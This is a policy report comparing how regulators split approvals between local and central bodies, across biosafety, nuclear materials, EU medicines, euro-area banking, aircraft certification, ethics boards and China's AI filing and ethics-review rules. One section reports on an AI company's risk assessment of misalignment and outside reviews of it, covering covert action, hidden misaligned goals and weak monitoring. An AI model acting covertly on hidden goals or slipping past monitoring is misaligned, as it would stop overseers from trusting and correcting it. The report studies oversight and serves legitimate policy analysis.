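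Compatibility requirements can prevent a state from being stricter than the NRC. The NRC has proposed dropping the principle that licensees should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. In WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that Indiana would not be able to give its workers more protection than the revised federal standards require. A university's biosafety committee, by contrast, can add precautions that NIH does not require.

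### Medicines: disagreement sends a case up

A company needs a marketing authorisation to sell a medicine in the European Union, and the type of medicine determines who grants it. Regulation No 726/2004 makes the central procedure compulsory for medicines made by genetic engineering and some other biotechnological methods, for gene and cell therapies, and for medicines with official rare-disease status. The procedure is also compulsory for new active substances that treat cancer, HIV/AIDS, diabetes, neurodegenerative diseases, autoimmune diseases or viral diseases. A committee of the European Medicines Agency has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The company can ask the committee to re-examine its opinion. The European Commission then decides for all member states.

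Companies may also choose the central procedure for other new substances and for significant innovations. Most other medicines, including most generics, go through national agencies. Even a generic of a centrally approved medicine can take the national route, because regulators already know the active substance and mainly have to check that the generic matches the original.

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries through the national route needs a full assessment in only one. That country's agency writes an assessment report, and the others have 90 days to accept it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a country may refuse only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. If one refuses, a coordination group of national agencies has 60 days to settle the dispute. If the group fails, the case goes to the European Medicines Agency's committee for an opinion and then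 to the Commission, whose decision binds the countries involved. Meanwhile, countries that accepted the report can authorise the medicine if the company asks.

Like the disagreement rule that Berger and colleagues tested, this procedure saves the central body work, but no case reaches that body if every country accepts a mistaken report. EU law partly closes this gap by letting a member state or the Commission refer a medicine to the agency when the interests of the whole Union are at stake, even years after approval. In September 2019 the Commission referred ranitidine, a heartburn drug that national agencies had authorised, after tests found a probable carcinogen in some products. In April 2020 the agency recommended suspending all ranitidine medicines in the EU.

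Europe's national medicines agencies compare their systems through a shared benchmarking programme. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no equivalent of the NRC's audits, which can lead to probation. The national agencies also do much of the EMA's scientific work. They supply the assessors who examine central applications, and each member state nominates a member of the EMA's main committee. Local reviewers therefore learn from central cases, but they may also miss the same problems in both local and central reviews.

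The list of medicines that must use the central route has grown since 1995, when it covered only biotechnology medicines. The EU added new substances for cancer, HIV/AIDS, diabetes and neurodegenerative diseases in 2005, then new substances for autoimmune and viral diseases, along with gene and cell therapies, in 2008. The Commission proposed a wider overhaul of medicines law in 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed on it in December 2025. The reform keeps both the central and the national routes.

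### Banking: the centre can take a case

The European Central Bank has supervised banks in the euro area since November 2014, under Regulation 1024/2013. It directly supervises roughly 110 "significant" banking groups, which hold about four-fifths of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise the nearly 2,000 other banks.

A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its country's annual output and are at least €5 billion. The three most significant banks in each country qualify whatever their size, as do banks that have requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds. The ECB can also add banks with large cross-border business. A bank becomes significant when it grows past a threshold, but it normally loses that status only after staying below the thresholds for three consecutive years, so it doesn't change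 supervisor every time its assets dip.

The ECB grants and withdraws the licences of all banks, whatever their size, and can block the purchase of a large stake in any of them. A new bank applies to the national authority for its licence, and that authority can refuse on its own. If it wants to approve, it sends the ECB a draft decision, which takes effect unless the ECB objects within ten working days. The ECB can extend that period once, by another ten working days. Both levels must therefore accept a new bank, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, although the ECB's silence counts as acceptance.

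The ECB also has a call-in power. It can take over direct supervision of a smaller bank at any time, on its own initiative or at the national authority's request, if this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. In 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, at the Latvian authority's request, and that August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail. For smaller banks it does not supervise directly, the ECB issues general instructions to national authorities, collects information from them and reviews how they supervise.

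Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), a German development bank, challenged direct ECB supervision in court. Its assets put it above the €30 billion threshold, but the regulation allows exceptions in "particular circumstances". L-Bank argued that it was a low-risk bank and that German supervision was sufficient. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in 2017 because L-Bank had not argued that national supervision could achieve the regulation's aims better than ECB supervision, which the exception required. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2019.

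The General Court also held that the EU's legislators had given the ECB exclusive power over the supervisory tasks in the regulation, which national authorities help it to carry out for smaller banks. On that reading, national authorities exercise the ECB's power, and the ECB takes back that power when it calls in a bank. L-Bank left ECB supervision by another route in June 2019, weeks after the final judgment, when a change to EU banking law exempted it and several other German development banks. The ECB's remit widened in 2021, when the largest investment firms began to need banking licences.

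### Patterns across the four systems

| | Biosafety (US) | Nuclear materials (US) | Medicines (EU) | Banking (euro area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local body decides | Most experiments | Most licences for radioactive materials | Most generics and older substances | Supervision of smaller banks |
| Centre decides | Certain drug-resistance and toxin work; most reductions in containment | Reactors, enrichment, imports and exports | Listed types of medicine, for the whole EU | Supervision of significant banks; all licences |
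| What sends a case up | Type of experiment, or a question from the committee | Type of facility or amount of material | Type of medicine, disagreement, or a referral | Size and importance, or call-in |
| How the centre checks local bodies | Registration, incident reports, loss of delegated power | Entry review and regular audits | Shared committees and benchmarking | Instructions, reporting, review of draft licences |
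| Recent direction | Routine decisions moving down, dangerous work moving up | More states taking over licences | Central list has grown | Exemptions for some banks, additions for investment firms |

Most of these triggers depend on facts an outsider can check, such as grams of plutonium, a bank's assets or the disease a medicine treats. They are easy to apply but can miss an unusual danger in a case that is small or looks familiar. The ECB can take over such a case, and a single worried government can refer a medicine. The NRC has no similar power over individual state licences, so the quality of its audits matters more.

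The number of cases helps to explain whether a central authority reviews each case itself or oversees the local bodies that do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses fewer than a hundred operating power reactors itself and leaves about 15,000 materials licences to the states. The potential harm also differs, since a radioactive source in a hospital can seriously injure people, but a reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate. There are similarly few frontier training runs, so a central authority could examine each one.

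Central authorities in nuclear regulation, medicines and banking all draw on local staff. State regulators join the NRC's audit teams, national assessors examine medicines for the European Medicines Agency, and national supervisors work in the ECB's teams for significant banks. This spreads scarce expertise but makes the second review less independent.

A central authority can reserve fewer decisions for itself as experience grows, usually by letting other bodies follow its precedents. NIH's Director decides on the first drug-resistance experiment of a given kind, and a lower office can approve later ones like it. Under the draft policy, local committees could likewise approve containment levels that NIH had already approved. The EU lets national agencies decide on copies of medicines that it first assessed centrally. Each arrangement depends on a record detailed enough for a reviewer to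 tell whether a new case matches the old one.

A shorter list shows that regulators have become more confident, but not that the work has become safer. Checking whether it is safer requires information about accidents and near misses in the cases that moved down. NIH's draft would create a national centre to analyse reports of these incidents, and NIH would promise not to use voluntary reports against an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

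## What goes wrong when local reviewers are weak or depend on the applicant?

Leaving decisions to a local reviewer works only if that reviewer can recognise a dangerous project and is willing to refuse it. Reviewers in aviation, medical research and medical devices have failed at one or the other, and investigators later worked out how. The first outside reviews of an AI company's safety claims show some of the same weaknesses.

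### The Boeing 737 MAX

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to its manufacturer. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, and they answered to FAA engineers. A newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, gives the authority to a unit inside the company. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose, paid and managed the unit's members. They checked designs, test results and safety analyses against the rules, and their finding that a part complied counted as the FAA's own. An FAA office of about 40 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

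The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It required both high g-forces and a high reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. After that, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

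This change made MCAS far more dangerous, but Boeing did not send the FAA's certification engineers a revised safety assessment. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look familiar. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and the local reviewer, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA, agreed. Rules that trigger extra review for new functions encourage this kind of relabelling.

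Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, which acted more than 20 times on the first flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the system itself was broken.

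In a narrower inquiry, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's delegated work on it was adequate. Indonesian investigators also found failures in maintenance and in the crew's response, so flawed certification was not the only cause of the first crash.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised engineers in Boeing's unit learned of this, but congressional investigators found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the unit's respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

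The central authority also made mistakes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers who interfere with the members' work face penalties. Applicants must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems and bars the FAA from rewarding its managers for meeting a manufacturer's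 schedule.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a written method to decide its level of involvement in each part of a certification project. For each part, it asks how likely it is that a failure to comply would go unnoticed and how badly that could affect safety. The likelihood depends on whether the design is novel, how complex it is and how well the company has performed in that field. A routine change to cabin lighting might need little attention, while a new flight-control function would need a lot.

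The method took effect only after the MAX was certified, so nobody knows whether it would have caught MCAS. The European agency had approved the aircraft in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work. An assessment of novelty also starts from the applicant's description, and Boeing's description was flawed.

### A fake study and three ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board must approve a trial of an experimental drug or device before it begins. Many boards belong to universities, but some are businesses paid by the company seeking approval. In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the system undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery.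 The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. Trials of such devices need the FDA's approval as well as a board's.

The investigators sent the study to three commercial boards. One approved it by seven votes to none after asking only for minor edits, such as a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. The board accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown that it hadn't. It also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

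The second board did ask for those results, and the third wanted a diagram of the planned incisions. Both raised so many questions that the investigators gave up. A member of the third board later called the study the riskiest he had seen there. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence, so even the careful reviewers took the applicant's identity on trust.

One of the three boards gave its approval, which shows that an applicant with something to hide could succeed and that reviewers working under the same rules could reach very different decisions. The result can't be used to estimate how often boards fail, because the investigators picked boards with relatively light paperwork, as such an applicant might.

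GAO also invented a board, advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services. A real company asked the board to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The department then accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake company's research. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such applications each month, and officials told GAO that they did not verify the information. They added that more checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because later steps in the funding process would probably expose a fraud. One of the boards that refused the study told Kutz that the department's approval number had made the company look credible.

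ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies. Commercial review kept growing, and GAO's 2023 report *Institutional Review Boards* found that independent boards reviewed nearly half of US research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from about a quarter in 2012. It also found that federal agencies inspected few boards each year.

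### Breast implants and a private certifier

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies assess riskier medical devices, rather than the European Medicines Agency. The manufacturer chooses and pays its certifier, and national authorities supervise the certifiers. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants.

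PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times over about a decade, but it gave notice each time, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. After surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French inspectors visited in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sent the company's founder to prison.

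A German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland would have caught the fraud if it had compared PIP's invoices for approved gel with PIP's production. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in some of the women's lawsuits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

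PIP deceived its certifier, so its case is weaker evidence of bias than Boeing's. It does show that a reviewer who examines only what the applicant has prepared can be deceived. Some proposals would license private verifiers to review AI models, and these verifiers could be misled in the same way if they saw only test results that the developer had selected.

### An AI company's assessment of its own risk

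Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own Claude models and publishes the results. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Anthropic developed Claude.

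METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

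For a licensing authority, the reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is rated low risk because it can't do much harm, its successor may not be low risk, whereas proven safeguards might carry over. An authority that saw only a "low" rating would not know when to reassess.

The review covers one section of one document, from a company that had agreed to outside scrutiny, so it provides little evidence about how other developers assess themselves. It also doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone or that the risk was actually high. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the document, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the evidence behind it. FAA engineers with an outdated safety assessment had been in much the same position. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but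 did neither.

Two other reviews fit the pattern. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold works like an escalation trigger, except that the company decides whether its models have crossed it.

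Outside reviewers have since gained better access. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need permission to publish.

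Redactions can still matter a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the stricter independence required of bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination, whereas METR's access depends on company policy.

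### Which remedies would have helped?

The most obvious remedy is to stop applicants from choosing and paying their reviewers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

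In the GAO test, two of the three boards asked hard questions even though applicants paid all of them, so payment doesn't fully explain weak review. Paying the reviewer independently would not have exposed PIP's hidden silicone either. It might have mattered more at Boeing, where the unit's members depended on the company for their salaries and careers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator with no financial ties still depends on the company if the company can withdraw the evaluator's access.

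Having a central authority recheck randomly chosen approvals would have helped only if the second reviewer had gathered new evidence. Rereading Boeing's outdated safety assessment would not have revealed the change to MCAS, and rereading PIP's quality records would not have revealed the industrial silicone. Undercover tests find rare failures faster than random checks because the authority submits the dangerous cases itself. If a reviewer approves 20% of dangerous projects, five independent test cases have a 67% chance of producing at least one wrongful approval. Nobody can fake a large training run convincingly, but an authority could give a verifier a model with a planted flaw and see whether the verifier finds it.

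When applicants can shop for a lenient reviewer, they need only one of the boards they try to approve their project. If each board approves 20% of dangerous projects and the boards judge independently, an applicant who can try three boards has a 49% chance of getting a dangerous project approved. The FDA considered requiring companies to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006. The EU's stricter device regulation bars manufacturers from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. China's AI ethics rules address a related problem by barring one centre from doing both reviews of a project. None of these rules would have helped with the MAX, because its reviewers worked for Boeing.

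Protected reporting fits the Boeing case best, since people inside the unit knew about the simulator test. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger whistleblower protection in the AI industry before any approval system begins. But legal protection may not be enough. An expert panel set up under the 2020 aviation law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay. Reporting also depends on an insider recognising the danger, and nobody on the board that approved GAO's study seems to have had doubts to report.

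An authority can also take delegated power back. Coast IRB closed within weeks of the test's publication, and other boards took over its work. Boeing was much harder to replace. In 2019 the FAA took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, but Boeing's unit kept most of its other powers. A threat to withdraw delegated power is credible only if someone else can do the work. If just one or two organisations can evaluate a frontier model properly, a central authority will hesitate to suspend one unless it has evaluators of its own.

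### The case for delegating anyway

Manufacturers often know their products better than a regulator can. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates to manufacturers. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that ending it would harm both safety and the industry. Central review can be superficial too, as with the three officials who handled 600 ethics-board filings a month.

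*Certified Safe* adds that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, while the FAA delegated heavily. That figure excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people but did not stem from a certification failure. Even so, delegation has been compatible with a very good safety record over millions of flights.

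The workload argument is weaker for frontier AI, because there are few large training runs and nothing like the thousands of routine findings needed to certify one aircraft. The argument from expertise is stronger, because the company that trained a model knows how it did so and has the staff and computers to test it, while an outside team may need weeks just to understand the evidence. A central authority could therefore let developers run most of the tests but decide for itself whether those tests are good enough. To do that, it would need access to the model and the underlying records, and developers would have to report any change that makes an earlier assessment out of date.

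## How does China divide AI approvals between local and central bodies?

China has two approval systems for AI, and the same project can need both. One covers generative AI services for the public, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs it with its local offices. The other covers the ethics of AI research and development and starts with a committee inside the organisation doing the work.

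### Filing a model, registering an application

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials apply that phrase to almost every public chatbot and image generator.

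On paper, this repeats a light procedure from 2022, which let providers of recommendation algorithms file up to ten working days after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes a second, much harder procedure in practice, which the CAC added for generative models without spelling it out in the measures. The account draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024.

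A company with its own chatbot usually completes the older algorithm filing first. For the second procedure, it submits a report on its security tests, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC hired outside agencies to do this questioning. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and the testers question it again. The filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it.

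The lawyers disagreed about what provincial offices do. Some said the provinces run their own tests, and others said they only forward documents to Beijing, which would add a step but not a second review. Practice may vary by province. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests focus on the model's output, above all on content the authorities forbid.

A company that builds an application on a filed model has less to do. It registers with the local CAC office, which mainly needs to know who runs the application, which model it uses and how the operator will keep it safe. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, reports that Mercedes-Benz and Volvo built their assistants on Chinese models that had already completed filing, while Siemens completed a separate filing for its own model in December 2025.

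Fine-tuning does not fit clearly into either procedure. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, another legal guide, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not normally require a new filing, but substantial retraining may. No published rule sets how much retraining requires one, so companies have to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do materially different things and who controls it. A company could therefore describe a new model as an adaptation.

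The insurer in the opening example might need neither procedure if only its own staff used the model to draft letters. If customers could chat with the model directly, the insurer would have to register the application, or perhaps file the fine-tuned model. The requirements are less clear for services sold to other businesses. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report that lawyers disagree about whether business customers count as "the public".

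Providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table compares these totals with earlier ones for February (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*), April (Mondaq) and August (ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

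| End of month, 2026 | Filings completed nationally | Registrations completed locally |
|---|---|---|
| February | 796 | 481 |
| April | 868 | 530 |
| August | 1,112 | 731 |
| October | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations almost doubled in eight months, while filings rose by 56%. New registrations and filings were nearly equal in number in January and February, but in September and October there were 224 registrations and 133 filings. The local offices are therefore taking a growing share of the work. The totals include only successful cases, so they can't show how strict the reviewers are.

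Local governments also treat filing and registration counts as an economic achievement. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) put the city's share of national model filings at 30%. In February, city officials announced that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter time may only reflect better-prepared applications, but a city competing for first place has a reason to be lenient, and no national reviewer checks its decisions on registrations.

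### Is filing a licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether registration lets the government decide which models go online or mainly tells it who is offering what. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that lawyers had seen many AI companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, wrote that regulators in practice treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

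Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view when a company offers its own model to the public, since officials test the model before launch and can block its release. Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm filing, and perhaps the registration of applications. The disagreement may come partly from terminology, because Chinese lawyers use the same word, *bei'an*, for both the light procedure and the demanding one.

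Filing is in effect a licence, because a company may not offer a public model without it. Later enforcement also supports this reading. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications and made failure to file or register one of its first targets. According to Mondaq, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase, though that figure also covers other violations. In December the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security described filing as an "admission procedure".

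It lacks some of a licence's usual safeguards, though. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep retrying for a long time without receiving a refusal with written reasons that they could challenge.

The police bureau added that filing is no proof of safety, and its own inspections show why. During 2026 local police examined models and services that had already completed filing or registration. IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the results, gives these findings:

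- More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data.
- More than 200 services had not met China's general cybersecurity requirements.
- One leading developer left the training and qualifications of its outsourced data labellers entirely to its supplier.
- Many companies thought that the filing of the underlying model covered their own applications, and so had not registered them.

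The bureau did not explain how police chose the companies, so the 60% figure may not apply to the whole industry. The problems also concern data handling and ordinary security more than dangerous abilities. Still, inspectors from a different agency found these problems by looking at how the companies worked, which a reviewer could not have done from an application.

The filing requirement depends on whether the public can use a service, not on the model's training compute or capabilities. It therefore does not cover internal deployment, which is a larger gap for frontier AI.

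### Ethics review inside the organisation

The second system can cover that earlier work. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates in full. The measures apply to research and development that may pose risks to, for example, human dignity, health or public order, whether or not a product reaches the public. They build on *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), in which the science ministry (科技部) and nine other bodies set general rules for research on people, animals and other ethically risky subjects.

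An ethics committee at the university, hospital or company running the project normally reviews it first. Under the 2023 measures, a committee needs at least seven members, including someone from outside the organisation. If an organisation has no committee, or its committee isn't able to do the review, it must commission a specialist service centre to do it. Provincial or central authorities may set up these centres and must supervise them.

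The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data, tests and expected users, along with an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet to judge whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the system is fair, controllable and explainable, whether people can trace responsibility for what it does, and whether it protects privacy. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, approve it after changes or refuse it. It can take longer over complex cases, and the measures contain no default rule for a missed deadline.

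Under a simplified route, two members can decide on projects with no more risk than everyday life, small changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and follow-up reviews where little has changed. The case goes to the full procedure if either member gives a negative opinion or has doubts, or if the two disagree. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree similarly escalates disagreements, but in the simplified route one member's doubt is enough to escalate a case.

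| Route | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Two or more committee members | Set by the committee |
| General | At least five committee members | 30 days, extendable |
| Expert re-examination | A group of outside experts, after the first review | A further 30 days |
| Emergency | The committee, and experts where the project needs them | Usually 72 hours in total |

The emergency route is for events such as public emergencies. If a project also needs expert re-examination, the first reviewer should normally finish within 36 hours, which leaves about 36 hours for the experts.

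After approval, the committee must review the project, generally at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or stop the work. Between reviews, project leaders must report changes in risk.

An applicant has three working days to appeal a refusal or required changes. The appeal goes to the committee or service centre that made the decision, not to a body that could overrule it. If the grounds are sufficient, a new decision must follow within seven working days. Only applicants can appeal, so an employee who thinks the committee approved something dangerous would have to report a violation instead.

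### Who takes the second look?

Three kinds of development work require expert re-examination:

- systems that combine people and machines and have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

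The longer list in the 2023 measures already included the same three kinds of AI project. The ministries can change the new list as needed, but it currently has no threshold for training compute and does not mention biological or cyber weapons. The developer in the opening example might still need re-examination because a general-purpose chatbot can influence public opinion, not because the model could design biological experiments.

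For these projects, approval by the committee or service centre is only preliminary. The organisation then applies for re-examination, and a group of experts considers whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, reporting within 30 days. The committee or service centre makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion, but the measures do not specify what happens if it disagrees. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months, and a significant change in risk requires another review and re-examination.

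The experts' job is to check the first reviewer's opinion, and the measures don't require them to test the system themselves. As with the 737 MAX, a gap in the applicant's documents could mislead reviewers at both levels.

The re-examination is often local too. State-owned companies under the central government, and universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant central department. Everyone else applies to the "local" authority, which the measures define as a department chosen by the provincial government. DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou and one of China's leading AI developers, would therefore apply to Zhejiang province, while a centrally owned telephone company with a much weaker model would apply to a central department.

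An applicant's place in the state hierarchy, not the size of the possible harm, determines who reviews its project. This follows existing lines of supervision, since ministries already oversee the institutions beneath them. This arrangement fits badly with Oates's guideline, because a model's harm can spread far beyond the province that approves it. Provinces may also delegate the re-examination to a service centre if it did not carry out the first review.

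Some projects may not need re-examination by experts if another procedure, such as the filing of generative AI, already makes ethical compliance a condition of approval. This avoids the kind of duplication that led NIH to end its national reviews of gene therapy. It could also exempt many public chatbots from the second item on the list, because the filing rules and the list both use influence over public opinion as a criterion. Those projects would still need the first ethics review, but their outside check would come just before release, after the model has been built, and would focus on its answers.

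### Ethics review in practice

There is little evidence on how the measures work. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces with national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The provinces were to refine their own rules, help organisations set up committees, explore service centres and develop technical standards from their experience of reviews. A month after the measures took effect, China was therefore still developing some of the rules, bodies and standards they rely on.

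On 26 August the ministry announced that it was organising ethics reviews in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). It did not say how many projects had been reviewed, refused or sent to experts. Such figures should eventually exist, because organisations must register every project on the re-examination list with a national platform and report on its progress.

One concern is the quality of the ethics committees. In an interview for 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong, a medical ethics scholar at Guangzhou Medical University, said institutions' ethics committees vary in ability. He argued that members need ethical awareness and technical knowledge, and that a committee without the right specialist should at least bring in an independent adviser. He was talking about medical research, where such committees have existed for much longer than in AI companies, so new committees at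 technology companies are unlikely to find the job easier.

### The proposal for a negative list

In August 2023, scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a different division. Their model law, a draft with no legal force, would have created a national AI authority to maintain a "negative list" of risky activities. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide AI on the list would first need a permit. Everything else would require only a filing.

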